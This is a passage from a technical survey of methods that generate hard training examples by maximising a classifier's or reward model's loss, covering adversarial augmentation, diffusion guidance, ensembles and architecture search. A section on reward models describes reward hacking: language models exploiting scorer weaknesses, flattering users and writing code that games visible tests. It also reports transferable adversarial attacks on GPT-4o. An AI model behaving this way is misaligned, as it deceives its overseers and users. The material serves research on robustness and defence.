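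If the slope itself increases at a rate $a$, the distance becomes $g/(\gamma - a)$. This holds only when $\gamma$ is larger than $a$. Otherwise, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the approximation has no maximum. Volpi and colleagues prove a version for many features under similar conditions. With the softmax loss, the slope is close to zero for examples where the network gives the right class a probability near one, so these examples hardly move at first. Misclassified examples move furthest.

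The experiments do not follow this theory closely. Volpi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, and accuracy on house numbers after two rounds stayed between 29.9% and 32.7%. Under the formula, the distances should differ by a factor of ten billion across this range. When $\gamma$ is small, the 15 steps of ascent probably end long before an example reaches its best position, so the number of steps determines the distance rather than $\gamma$.

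### Results on digits and road scenes

For the digit experiments, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on four other sets. SVHN contains house numbers, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on colourful backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from the post. The table gives accuracy with $\gamma = 1$.

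| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Accuracy improved on the three sets that look least like MNIST and fell slightly on USPS, which resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues tried 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and the number of rounds, and none matched ordinary training on USPS. They suggest that searching for the worst case misses shifts this mild.

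The size of a future shift is unknown, so they also trained seven models with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one for each test image. This ensemble did better than single models on the distant sets, but again not on USPS.

A harder test used computer-rendered road scenes, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Performance was measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. After training on highway scenes in one kind of weather or light, the method beat ordinary training in all 50 comparisons on two other places. When the training scenes were highways at night, it raised the average mIoU over ten test conditions from 13.1% to 21.8%. But when they were city scenes in spring, it did worse than ordinary training in nine of ten conditions,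 and the average fell from 20.2% to 17.9%.

*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) later reported a smaller gain from Volpi and colleagues' method on road scenes. When models were trained on highway scenes at dawn, the method raised the average from 18.7% to 19.7%, compared with the rise from 16.3% to 22.4% that Volpi and colleagues had reported for the same source. The training settings differed, so the size of the benefit seems to depend considerably on details other than the method.

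### When the old label becomes false

If gradient ascent closes the gaps in a handwritten 3, the result is an 8 with the label 3. The loss is very high, so the search keeps the image, and the classifier learns to label some 8s as 3s.

In practice, the infinite penalty for changing a label does not prevent wrong labels. The program copies the old label onto the new image, so the two labels always match, whatever the image shows, and the penalty never applies. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this in their version of the method, where they assume the label stays true if the steps are small enough.

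The penalty on feature distance gives real protection, but it also discourages the changes that raise the loss. The classifier's loss depends on the image only through its features, so a change cannot raise the loss without moving them. A dog that the network mistakes for a cat and a dog that has turned into a cat may also end up in the same place in feature space, although the first would be an excellent training example and the second a harmful one.

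Another remedy is a second classifier that checks the label. With its weights fixed, the generator's objective becomes

$$\ell_{\text{target}}(\tilde x, y) - \mu\, \ell_{\text{check}}(\tilde x, y)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the generated image and $\mu$ is the weight of the check. The generator then looks for images that the target gets wrong and the checker gets right. If the two classifiers are identical and $\mu$ is 1, the terms cancel and the generator has nothing to maximise. The checker therefore has to be better than the target on the very shift that matters. A checker trained only on photographs may fail to recognise a drawing of a dog, and it would then steer the generator away from the drawings that the target most needs.

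A designer can also train another network to reconstruct the original image from the altered one, and penalise the generator when the reconstruction is poor. If the generator has turned a dog into a cat, details of the dog are probably lost and the reconstruction suffers. NAS-OoD also constrains its generator to prevent such changes. The reconstruction penalty needs no labels, but the generator could avoid it by hiding the original in faint patterns that people would not notice. The penalty also discourages some harmless changes, such as turning a photograph into a pencil drawing, because the network cannot recover the colours.

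### Moving further from the training data

Qiao and colleagues thought that Volpi and colleagues' penalty kept the altered images too close to the source. They kept the penalty and added a reward for looking unfamiliar:

$$\max_{x^+} \; \ell(\theta; x^+, y) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|h(x^+) - h(x)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x^+ - V(x^+)\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^+$ the altered one, and $V$ an autoencoder trained on the source data. Autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the last term rewards reconstruction error to push the altered image away from the source data in pixel space, while the middle term keeps it near the original in feature space. This reward is the opposite of a reconstruction penalty that protects the label. Adding it raised the measured distance between source and altered images from 0.032 to 0.078.

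To train the classifier, the program takes a trial step on source data in each round, measures the loss of the resulting weights on the altered images, and then updates the original weights using both this loss and the loss on source data. This is meant to favour steps on source data that also help on shifted data.

On the four sets of digit images, average accuracy was 49.3% for ordinary training, 54.6% for Volpi and colleagues' method and 59.5% for the new one. The new method's accuracy fell to 55.4% without the reward for unfamiliar images, but only to 58.7% without the penalty on feature distance. False labels were apparently not a serious problem for these digits, perhaps because the small number of ascent steps already limits how much the images change. Accuracy was highest with three altered copies of the source and fell with each further copy, so too much alteration still did harm.

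The benefit was larger for stronger shifts. Qiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Their method raised accuracy from 87.8% with ordinary training to 90.5% at the mildest of five severity levels, and from 56.1% to 65.6% at the most severe.

*Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Qiao and Peng, 2021) came closer to a loss-maximising generator. It used an auxiliary network, trained to raise the classifier's loss subject to a penalty on feature distance, instead of a separate search for each image. The network outputs the mean and spread of random noise, which the method adds to the features inside the classifier. This produces no image, so a person can't check whether a changed example still belongs to its class.

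The program sometimes softens a label to limit the harm if it is false. It gives the true class a probability below one and divides the rest equally among the other classes, then blends the result with the original label. For a dog, a softened label of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) blended equally with (1, 0, 0) gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the features no longer resemble a dog's, the classifier learns the wrong answer with less confidence.

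Qiao and Peng compared these methods with adversarial training and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. The table shows average accuracy over the four digit sets, and over CIFAR-10-C for two network architectures.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10-C, AllConv | CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.3% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
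| Adversarial training with PGD | not reported | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Mixup | 50.1% | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| Volpi and colleagues | 54.6% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 59.5% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Qiao and Peng | 61.3% | 79.6% | 83.4% |

Adversarial training helped a little, and the methods that allow larger changes helped more. Mixup creates examples without using a model's loss, yet it beat Volpi and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10-C with both architectures. A gain over ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that maximising the loss helps.

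### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's loss

Gradient ascent on pixels rarely produces a new background or style, but a text-to-image diffusion model can produce both. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) trains the prompt of such a model to maximise a classifier's loss, leaving the diffusion model's weights unchanged. The prompt is a few lists of numbers instead of words, so gradient ascent can adjust it. The method generates images from the prompt, computes the classifier's loss on them, and sends the gradient back through the steps of the diffusion model to the prompt. The trained prompt can then produce any number of hard images, so the method gives a loss-maximising generator with very few trainable parameters.

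To preserve the label in classification, the program keeps the animal's pixels and has the diffusion model paint only the surroundings. This was not enough on iWildCam, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. With cross-entropy as the target, the prompt could add an elephant beside a giraffe. The classifier then predicted "elephant", which made the loss high, but the label "giraffe" no longer described the whole picture.

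Yeo and colleagues solved this by rewarding the generator for the classifier's uncertainty instead of its loss. Suppose the label is "dog" and the classes are dog, cat and horse. If the classifier confidently predicts "cat", with probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the loss is 4.6, but the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, is only 0.11. For the uncertain prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the loss is 0.9 and the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. A generator that maximises entropy therefore gets little reward for adding a recognisable cat. But it also misses real dogs that the classifier confidently labels as cats, which loss maximisation is good at finding. The choice between entropy and loss resembles the one between Lee and colleagues' generator and Sricharan and Srivastava's.

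The clearest test without any information about the shift was on depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to each point in a picture of a room. An add-on makes the diffusion model follow a given depth map, so the map can serve as the label. Some prompts still produced rooms that did not match the map, so Yeo and colleagues stopped the search once the loss reached a threshold and, in one version, started each image from a noisy copy of the original. The table gives one network's errors, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). The 3D corruptions take the geometry of the scene into account, and Replica is a different set of rooms.

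| Added training images | Clean images | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Loss-maximising prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| The same, starting from the original | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |

On common corruptions, only the loss-maximising prompts helped. On 3D corruptions, random prompts brought most of the improvement, and maximising the loss added a little more. Error on clean images rose from 2.35 to 2.59, a decline in performance similar to the one Volpi and colleagues found on USPS. Alternating between generator and learner for eight cycles gave about the same error as a single cycle with the same total number of prompts.

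Generated images can also be hard in ways that are irrelevant to the test set. In the Waterbirds dataset, the training pictures show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the test set also has the opposite combinations. When Yeo and colleagues added few images, loss-maximising prompts did about as well as the plain prompt "nature", and when they added many, the loss-maximising prompts did worse. The classifier got the generated images wrong, but they did not look like the test pictures. When a text description of the test backgrounds also guided the prompts, they produced the missing combinations and gave the best accuracy with few images. This guidance requires some advance knowledge of the shift, so it can't be used in a method meant for unseen shifts.

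### How hard the examples should be

In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) also use entropy, but they train a classifier on synthetic images alone. They generate a first set of images from class names and train the classifier until its accuracy on real validation images stops improving. They then generate more images, adding the gradient of the classifier's entropy to each step of the diffusion model, and resume training on the larger set. On ImageNet-1K, 640,000 images made this way gave better accuracy than 13 million made without guidance.

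In a longer run, the classifier reached 57.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, compared with 44.6% for a classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs. On ordinary photographs, it scored far lower than that classifier, at 55.1% compared with 82.6%. Much of the advantage on ImageNet-R probably comes from the diffusion model, whose training images likely included many drawings and paintings. An earlier classifier trained on 64 million synthetic images without entropy guidance had already reached 52.5% on ImageNet-R. On sketches, the unguided classifier and the one trained on photographs both scored about 32%, while the guided one reached 36.0%.

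Stronger guidance improved accuracy only up to a point. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that the images with the highest entropy include harmful outliers. *Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) similarly reports that moderately difficult images helped most, easy ones added little and extremely difficult ones tended to lower accuracy. Both results are evidence against maximising the loss without a limit, because the images with the highest loss are among the harmful ones.

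One alternative is to score each generated image by its estimated effect on the classifier. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) uses this score as the reward when training the diffusion model with reinforcement learning. Images with high scores tended to lie near the boundary between classes. The score correlated only weakly (−0.24) with the classifier's loss on validation images.

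*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) notes that methods which find a classifier's difficult cases and generate images for them require much more computation than ordinary augmentation, because generation and training must alternate. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that entropy guidance made each image take 1.82 times as long to produce. Generating a large pool and keeping the most uncertain images took about five times as much computation as guidance to reach similar accuracy.

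A fixed set of hard images also becomes outdated. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that images the classifier got wrong when they were added had often been easier for it earlier in training. For the class "school bus", the first guided images had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

Difficulty also depends on the classifier's architecture. Yeo and colleagues made two sets of wildlife images, one guided by a convolutional network (ResNet) and one by a vision transformer (ViT), and trained both networks on each set. The ResNet reached about 84% accuracy with either set, compared with 72.9% when trained on images from a plain prompt. The ViT reached 77.2% when trained on the ViT-guided images but only 72.6% on the ResNet-guided ones, slightly below its 73.1% with plain-prompt images.

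## Maximising the loss of several models at once

A generator with one target model can raise the loss by exploiting a quirk of that model. For example, if an animal classifier treats faint stripes as a sign of a horse, the generator can put faint stripes on every dog. This keeps the loss high but does not help train a different classifier. Yeo and colleagues' wildlife images may be an example, since those made with a ResNet as the target did not help a vision transformer. With several target models, the generator gains less from a weakness that only one of them has, provided that the designer combines the losses suitably.

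### How far errors carry over to other models

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An adversarial example transfers if it is also mislabelled by a model that wasn't used to make it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer among five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They altered 100 photographs that all five had classified correctly.

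Examples made on one network always fooled that network and usually fooled the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair. But the specific wrong answer rarely transferred. When the alteration aimed at a chosen wrong class, the source network gave that class every time, while the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then made examples on four networks together and tested them on the fifth. When the alterations were meant to cause any wrong answer, the fifth network's accuracy was between 0% and 6%, even though these alterations were smaller than the single-network ones. When they were meant to produce a chosen class, the fifth network gave that class for 11% to 46% of the images. These targeted alterations were larger than the single-network ones, but enlarging the single-network alterations had not helped them transfer.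 The targeted success rate was lowest for GoogLeNet (11%) and VGG-16 (24%). It was higher for the three ResNets, perhaps because the other two ResNets were always among the four sources.

The geometry of the networks helps explain these results. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so a small step that raises one network's loss hardly affects another's. If four gradients have equal length and are exactly at right angles, a step in their average direction raises each loss half as fast as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient. However, the regions that the networks classified correctly had closely aligned boundaries, so a larger change tended to cross several boundaries together. For one photograph of a fish, VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong answers close to the original image, which the other networks lacked.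 A generator that targeted only VGG-16 could settle in such a pocket.

Later results vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that transfer kept improving as source models were added, and reports success rates above 90% on the commercial model GPT-4o. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), examples made on four models fooled two convolutional networks about 78% of the time, but two transformers only 30% and 34% of the time. A designer who wants generated images to be hard for many kinds of network therefore has a reason to target different architectures. However, all these tests used small changes to existing images, and errors caused by a new background or viewpoint may transfer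 differently.

### Why some targets should stay fixed

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the network being trained, so that network's weights affect how strong the attack is. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that when the attack takes only a single step along the gradient, the network can lower its training loss without becoming robust. It can do this by curving its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient points in a poor direction for the attack. The attack then produces weak examples, and the network learns little from them.

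They found this problem in an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks. The network misclassified only 26.6% of images under a one-step attack, but 64.8% when the attack began with a small random step away from the image. Adversarial examples made using this network were also weaker against other, undefended networks.

The remedy adds examples made on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the network being trained or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images with examples made on that network. Training cannot weaken the examples made on the fixed networks. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. Its last column is the highest error over a set of attacks made on three networks that were not used in training.

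| Network and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst attack made on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
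| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding two fixed networks cut the worst transferred error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to 34.0%, but adding a third cut it by only another 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of the examples. An attack on all three held-out networks together did no better than attacks on each one separately, whereas the joint attack did better in the five-network tests. The trained networks remained vulnerable to stronger attacks aimed directly at them. The Inception ResNet finished first of 70 defences in the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy against attacks submitted by other teams.

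The same problem could affect a loss-maximising generator, because it also follows the classifier's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues mention a trained generator as an alternative to their method, but expect it would need careful tuning because the generator or the classifier could overpower the other. Fixed targets reduce this risk, but the generator also needs the classifier as a target to keep finding new weaknesses. Using both kinds of target, as their method does, seems a reasonable compromise.

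### Ways to combine the losses

Suppose the generator produces two images of dogs, and we measure the cross-entropy loss of three target models on each. The losses are 6.0, 0.2 and 0.1 on image A, and 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 on image B. Maximising the mean or the maximum loss selects image A, which only one model gets badly wrong. Image B is selected if we maximise the minimum loss or the loss of the models' averaged probabilities.

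| Rule | Image A | Image B | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the losses | 2.10 | 1.70 | A |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 1.8 | A |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1.6 | B |
| Loss of the averaged probabilities | 0.55 | 1.70 | B |

The maximum offers no protection against the quirks of a single model. The mean offers only a little, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a large enough loss on one model can outweigh low losses on all the others. The minimum protects best, because it counts only the loss of the model that does best on the image. However, its gradient comes from one model at a time and can change abruptly when a different model becomes the best.

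The last rule averages the probabilities that the models give to the right class and then takes the logarithm. Since a loss of $\ell_m$ corresponds to a probability of $e^{-\ell_m}$, the combined loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_{\text{avg}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{-\ell_m}\Big), \qquad \nabla \ell_{\text{avg}} = \sum_m w_m \nabla \ell_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{e^{-\ell_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}}$$

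The weights $w_m$ are largest for the models that still classify the image correctly. On image A they are about 0.1%, 47% and 52%, so the generator mostly targets the two models it has not yet fooled. The combined loss is in effect a smooth minimum of the models' losses. If one of the three models is certain of the right class, the combined loss cannot exceed $\log 3$, or about 1.10, however high the other two losses are.

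Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities in their experiments, and *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) notes that earlier methods for attacking several models typically weight them equally. Even with equal weights, a combined objective may not fool every model. When images were altered to make the networks predict a chosen class, each of the four source networks predicted that class for between 63% and 99% of the images.

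Rules that guard against quirks reward the generator more for false labels. If it turns the dog into a real cat and keeps the label "dog", all three models might have a loss of 4.6. The minimum and the averaged probabilities then score this image far above A and B, because every competent model recognises the cat and so has a high loss on the label "dog". The maximum still scores A highest. A designer who uses the minimum or the averaged probabilities therefore needs an especially reliable constraint on the label.

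### Errors that every model shares

Models trained on the same data can share an error that none of these rules reveals. Suppose all the dogs in the training photographs stand on lawns, and all three classifiers have learned to treat grass as a sign of a dog. A generator given the label "dog" produces an empty lawn. Each model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, so each loss is about 0.1, and every rule also gives about 0.1. The image exposes a serious error but gets a low score, because the label is wrong in the same way as the models. If the generator produced a dog on sand that all three models called a horse, every rule would give it a high score.

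Work on reward models, which score a language model's responses, provides direct evidence of shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models to produce responses that several reward models together scored highly. Fewer bad responses received high scores, but some still did because the reward models made similar errors. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, worked better together than those that differed only in the final stage. Image classifiers may also share errors. When Liu and colleagues altered their fish photograph along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as "orange".

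### Loss and disagreement

Computing a loss requires a target, such as a known class or a uniform spread for outliers. Disagreement requires only the models' predictions, so a generator can maximise it without anyone deciding what the image shows. One common measure is the mutual information

$$I(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

where $p_m(x)$ is the whole prediction of model $m$ and $H$ is the entropy. It is high when each model is confident but their average is not. The table applies it to three models and a drawing of a dog. "Confident" means a probability of 0.98 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others.

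| Predictions of the three models | Mean loss for the label "dog" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All confident of "cat" | 4.61 | 0 |
| One confident of each class | 3.08 | 0.99 |
| All evenly spread | 1.10 | 0 |

Maximising the loss would find the worst case, in which all three models confidently make the same mistake, but only if the label is right. Maximising disagreement would miss this case, as would Mukhoti and colleagues' generator, which uses disagreement among architectures.

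Disagreement is more useful when the target models differ from one another. One way to make them differ is to train them to agree on the training data and disagree on OOD images, but this requires already having OOD images. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) uses hard training examples instead. The method has no generator, but the models it trains could serve as more varied targets for one.

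Each training example $n$ receives a weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss of the models' averaged logits on the example, and $\bar\ell$ is the average of this loss over the batch. Early in training, an example with a loss of 4 in a batch with an average of 2 has a weight of 1. Later, an example with a loss of 1 in a batch with an average of 0.5 has a weight of 4. The method thus concentrates on hard examples, and relies on the models' judgement of what is hard only once they have learned something.

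The weight multiplies a penalty for agreement between two models. If the models give probabilities $a$ and $b$ to the class the first model predicts, the penalty is $-\log(a(1-b) + b(1-a))$. It is about 3.24 when both probabilities are 0.98 and about 0.03 when they are 0.98 and 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy still trains both models to predict the right label, so the two parts of the objective conflict most on hard examples.

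Rubinstein and colleagues applied this to the last two layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, an ensemble of 50 models reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for a single model and 42.5% for 50 models trained with different settings but no penalty for agreement. Accuracy on corrupted images hardly improved.

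As a detector, an ensemble of five models scored each image by adding up, over all classes, the highest probability that any of the models gave to that class. AUROC was 97.7% on iNaturalist, a set of pictures of plants and animals outside the ImageNet classes, compared with 95.8% for a single model's confidence. This came at a price, because accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 85.4% to 82.9%. The ensemble that best detected corrupted images was only 1.0% accurate, since its five models gave five different answers to almost every image, corrupted or not. (The appendix lists an accuracy of 85.3% beside nearly the same detection scores, apparently taking the two figures from differently trained ensembles.)

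The measure of disagreement mattered a great deal. On the same kind of ensemble, measuring disagreement by mutual information gave an AUROC of only 50.3% to 58.6% across four test sets, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A generator trained to raise mutual information on these models would probably learn little about which images are unfamiliar.

### Training reward models on responses that fool them

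*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) applies a similar loop to text, and does train a model's weights on the generator's output. Engineers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model often drifts towards responses that are unlike any in the pairs and that the reward model scores highly by mistake, which is called reward hacking.

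The generator here is a second language model. It learns to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores very low. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it receives

$$\begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that the second case always pays less than the first. Bukharin and colleagues rescale all scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and try values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that the two models score at 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that they score at 3 and 1 earns −7. The objective resembles the earlier one with a second classifier that checks the label. It maximises a gap between two models, not their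 combined loss.

A large gap is also a sign that a response is out of distribution. In a test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, the gap had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of generated responses (−0.70). Disagreement between reward models thus seems informative mainly when it is large.

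After training the generator, the program keeps the responses that have an above-average score from the target and an unusually large gap. It pairs each with an ordinary response and automatically labels the ordinary one as better. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the generator could no longer find responses that fooled the new model.

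Human judges checked the method's response pairs for three existing reward models. They confirmed that the targeted model scored the worse response higher in 100% of pairs for Skywork 27B, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. If the training pairs were similar, up to a fifth of their automatic labels would be wrong or doubtful. The three models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

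Successful responses transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, in contrast to the results for image classifiers. This is partly because the design rewards the generator for responses that the second model rejects. In the test with the larger reward model as judge, 92.9% of attacks met a strict criterion of success when the second model had a heavy weight, but only 16.4% did when the two reward models had equal weight.

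Before reward hacking set in, language models trained with the new reward models improved for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the test with the larger reward model as judge, their best performance was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect this was because the generated responses were too similar. A simpler method that uses responses to other prompts as extra training examples was competitive but less stable.

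*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) later used the method as a baseline in experiments that include flattery of the user and code written to exploit visible tests. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) independently supports the general idea, using a different way of generating adversarial text. Language models trained with its adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model used as a judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not increase this preference significantly more than a medium amount did.

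Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their generator misses any response that all the reward models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind, and adding a second reward model with the same training history would do little to expose them.

### The cost of several models

Using $M$ target models requires training all $M$ and running every generated image through each. With the mean of their losses, the program must also send a gradient back through all $M$. With the maximum or minimum, it can compute all the losses first and then send a gradient back through only one model. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, five target models need the compute of about ten forward passes per batch with the mean and six with the minimum. Processing the models one after another saves memory but takes longer.

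Tramèr and colleagues note that engineers can compute the gradients of fixed networks once for the whole training set and reuse them. They cannot do this with a generator, because its images change as it learns. But training with fixed networks took more passes through the data, 280 instead of 187 for Inception v3. For the reward models, two rounds of the full procedure took 672 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

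Using only some of the models at each step can save time and memory. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, attacking four models together took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory. Selecting three of the four at a time took 4.6 minutes and 13.3 GB, with the same average success rate of 45.2%. Using the same three models throughout lowered the rate to 40.6%. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly compare one random pair of models per batch. For an ensemble of five, this cut the time for a pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53.

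Models can also share most of their weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that ensembles of reward models require repeated training and inference, so some researchers train only a small set of added weights for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design in which several output layers share one network. A supernet goes further and holds many architectures in a single set of weights. But the results on pretraining suggest that models that share weights are likely to share errors, so the ensembles that need the least compute may be the least useful as targets.

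## Architecture search against a loss-maximising generator

*NAS-OoD* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator against a supernet and uses the generated images to choose a classifier's architecture. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically compares many network designs, usually by testing them on held-out images from the training distribution. This favours designs that do well on more images of the same kind. To find a design that would also do well under covariate shift, Bai and colleagues replaced the held-out images with generated ones that the supernet gets wrong.

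### One network that holds many designs

The supernet consists of repeated blocks called cells. Each cell is a small graph whose nodes hold intermediate results. Each edge applies an operation to one node's result and passes the output to a later node. The operation might be max-pooling, passing the input on unchanged, or a dilated convolution, whose filter skips pixels to cover a wider area. Choosing one operation for every edge defines an architecture. With five candidates on each of eight edges, a cell would have 390,625 possible designs.

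Nobody can train that many networks separately, so the supernet applies every candidate operation on every edge and takes a weighted average of the results:

$$z_j = \sum_{i<j}\sum_k s_k^{(i,j)}\, o_k(z_i), \qquad s_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{e^{\alpha_k^{(i,j)}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_l^{(i,j)}}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the result at node $j$, $o_k$ is a candidate operation, and $s_k^{(i,j)}$ is its share on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. The shares come from a softmax over the architecture parameters $\alpha$, which gradient descent can adjust. Suppose a convolution and a pooling operation each have a share of 0.5 on some edge. If a larger share for the convolution would lower the loss, one gradient step might change the shares to 0.57 and 0.43. The final architecture has one operation on each edge it keeps.

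### The generator and its constraints

The training data come from $K$ domains, which are sources or styles of image such as photographs and cartoons. The generator $G$ receives a training image $x$ and the label $\tilde k$ of an extra domain, number $K+1$, for which no images exist. It returns a new version of the image. The search problem is

$$\min_\alpha \max_G \; \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x, \tilde k)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_\omega \ell_{\text{train}}(\omega, \alpha, x)$$

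and $\omega$ stands for the supernet's ordinary weights, such as the numbers in its filters. The generator looks for images with a high loss, and the search looks for an architecture with a low loss on them, given weights that fit the real images.

Two further losses are meant to keep a dog a dog. The cycle-consistency loss is a reconstruction penalty in which the same generator makes the change and undoes it:

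$$\ell_{\text{cycle}} = \big\| G(G(x_k, \tilde k), k) - x_k \big\|_1$$

The generator converts a photograph to the new domain and back, and a loss term penalises every difference in pixel values between the result and the original. The label loss is the cross-entropy of a small convolutional classifier, already trained on the real images, with the original class as the target.

A generator that returned every image unchanged would have no cycle loss and usually a low label loss, so only training it to raise the supernet's loss moves its output away from the training data. Bai and colleagues show examples in which the backgrounds, textures and colours have changed.

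### What the generated images train

Each round of the search starts with a batch of labelled training images and takes these steps:

1. The generator converts the images to the new domain.
2. The generator's weights change to lower the cycle and label losses.
3. The supernet's weights $\omega$ change to lower the loss on the real images.
4. The generator's weights change to raise the supernet's loss on the generated images.
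5. The architecture parameters $\alpha$ change to lower that same loss.

Finding $\omega^*(\alpha)$ exactly would require training the supernet to completion after every change to $\alpha$, so step 3 approximates it with a single update.

The algorithm uses generated images only to help choose the classifier's architecture. The supernet's weights never train on them, although Bai and colleagues write in their appendix that generating worst-case samples "helps train a robust classifier".

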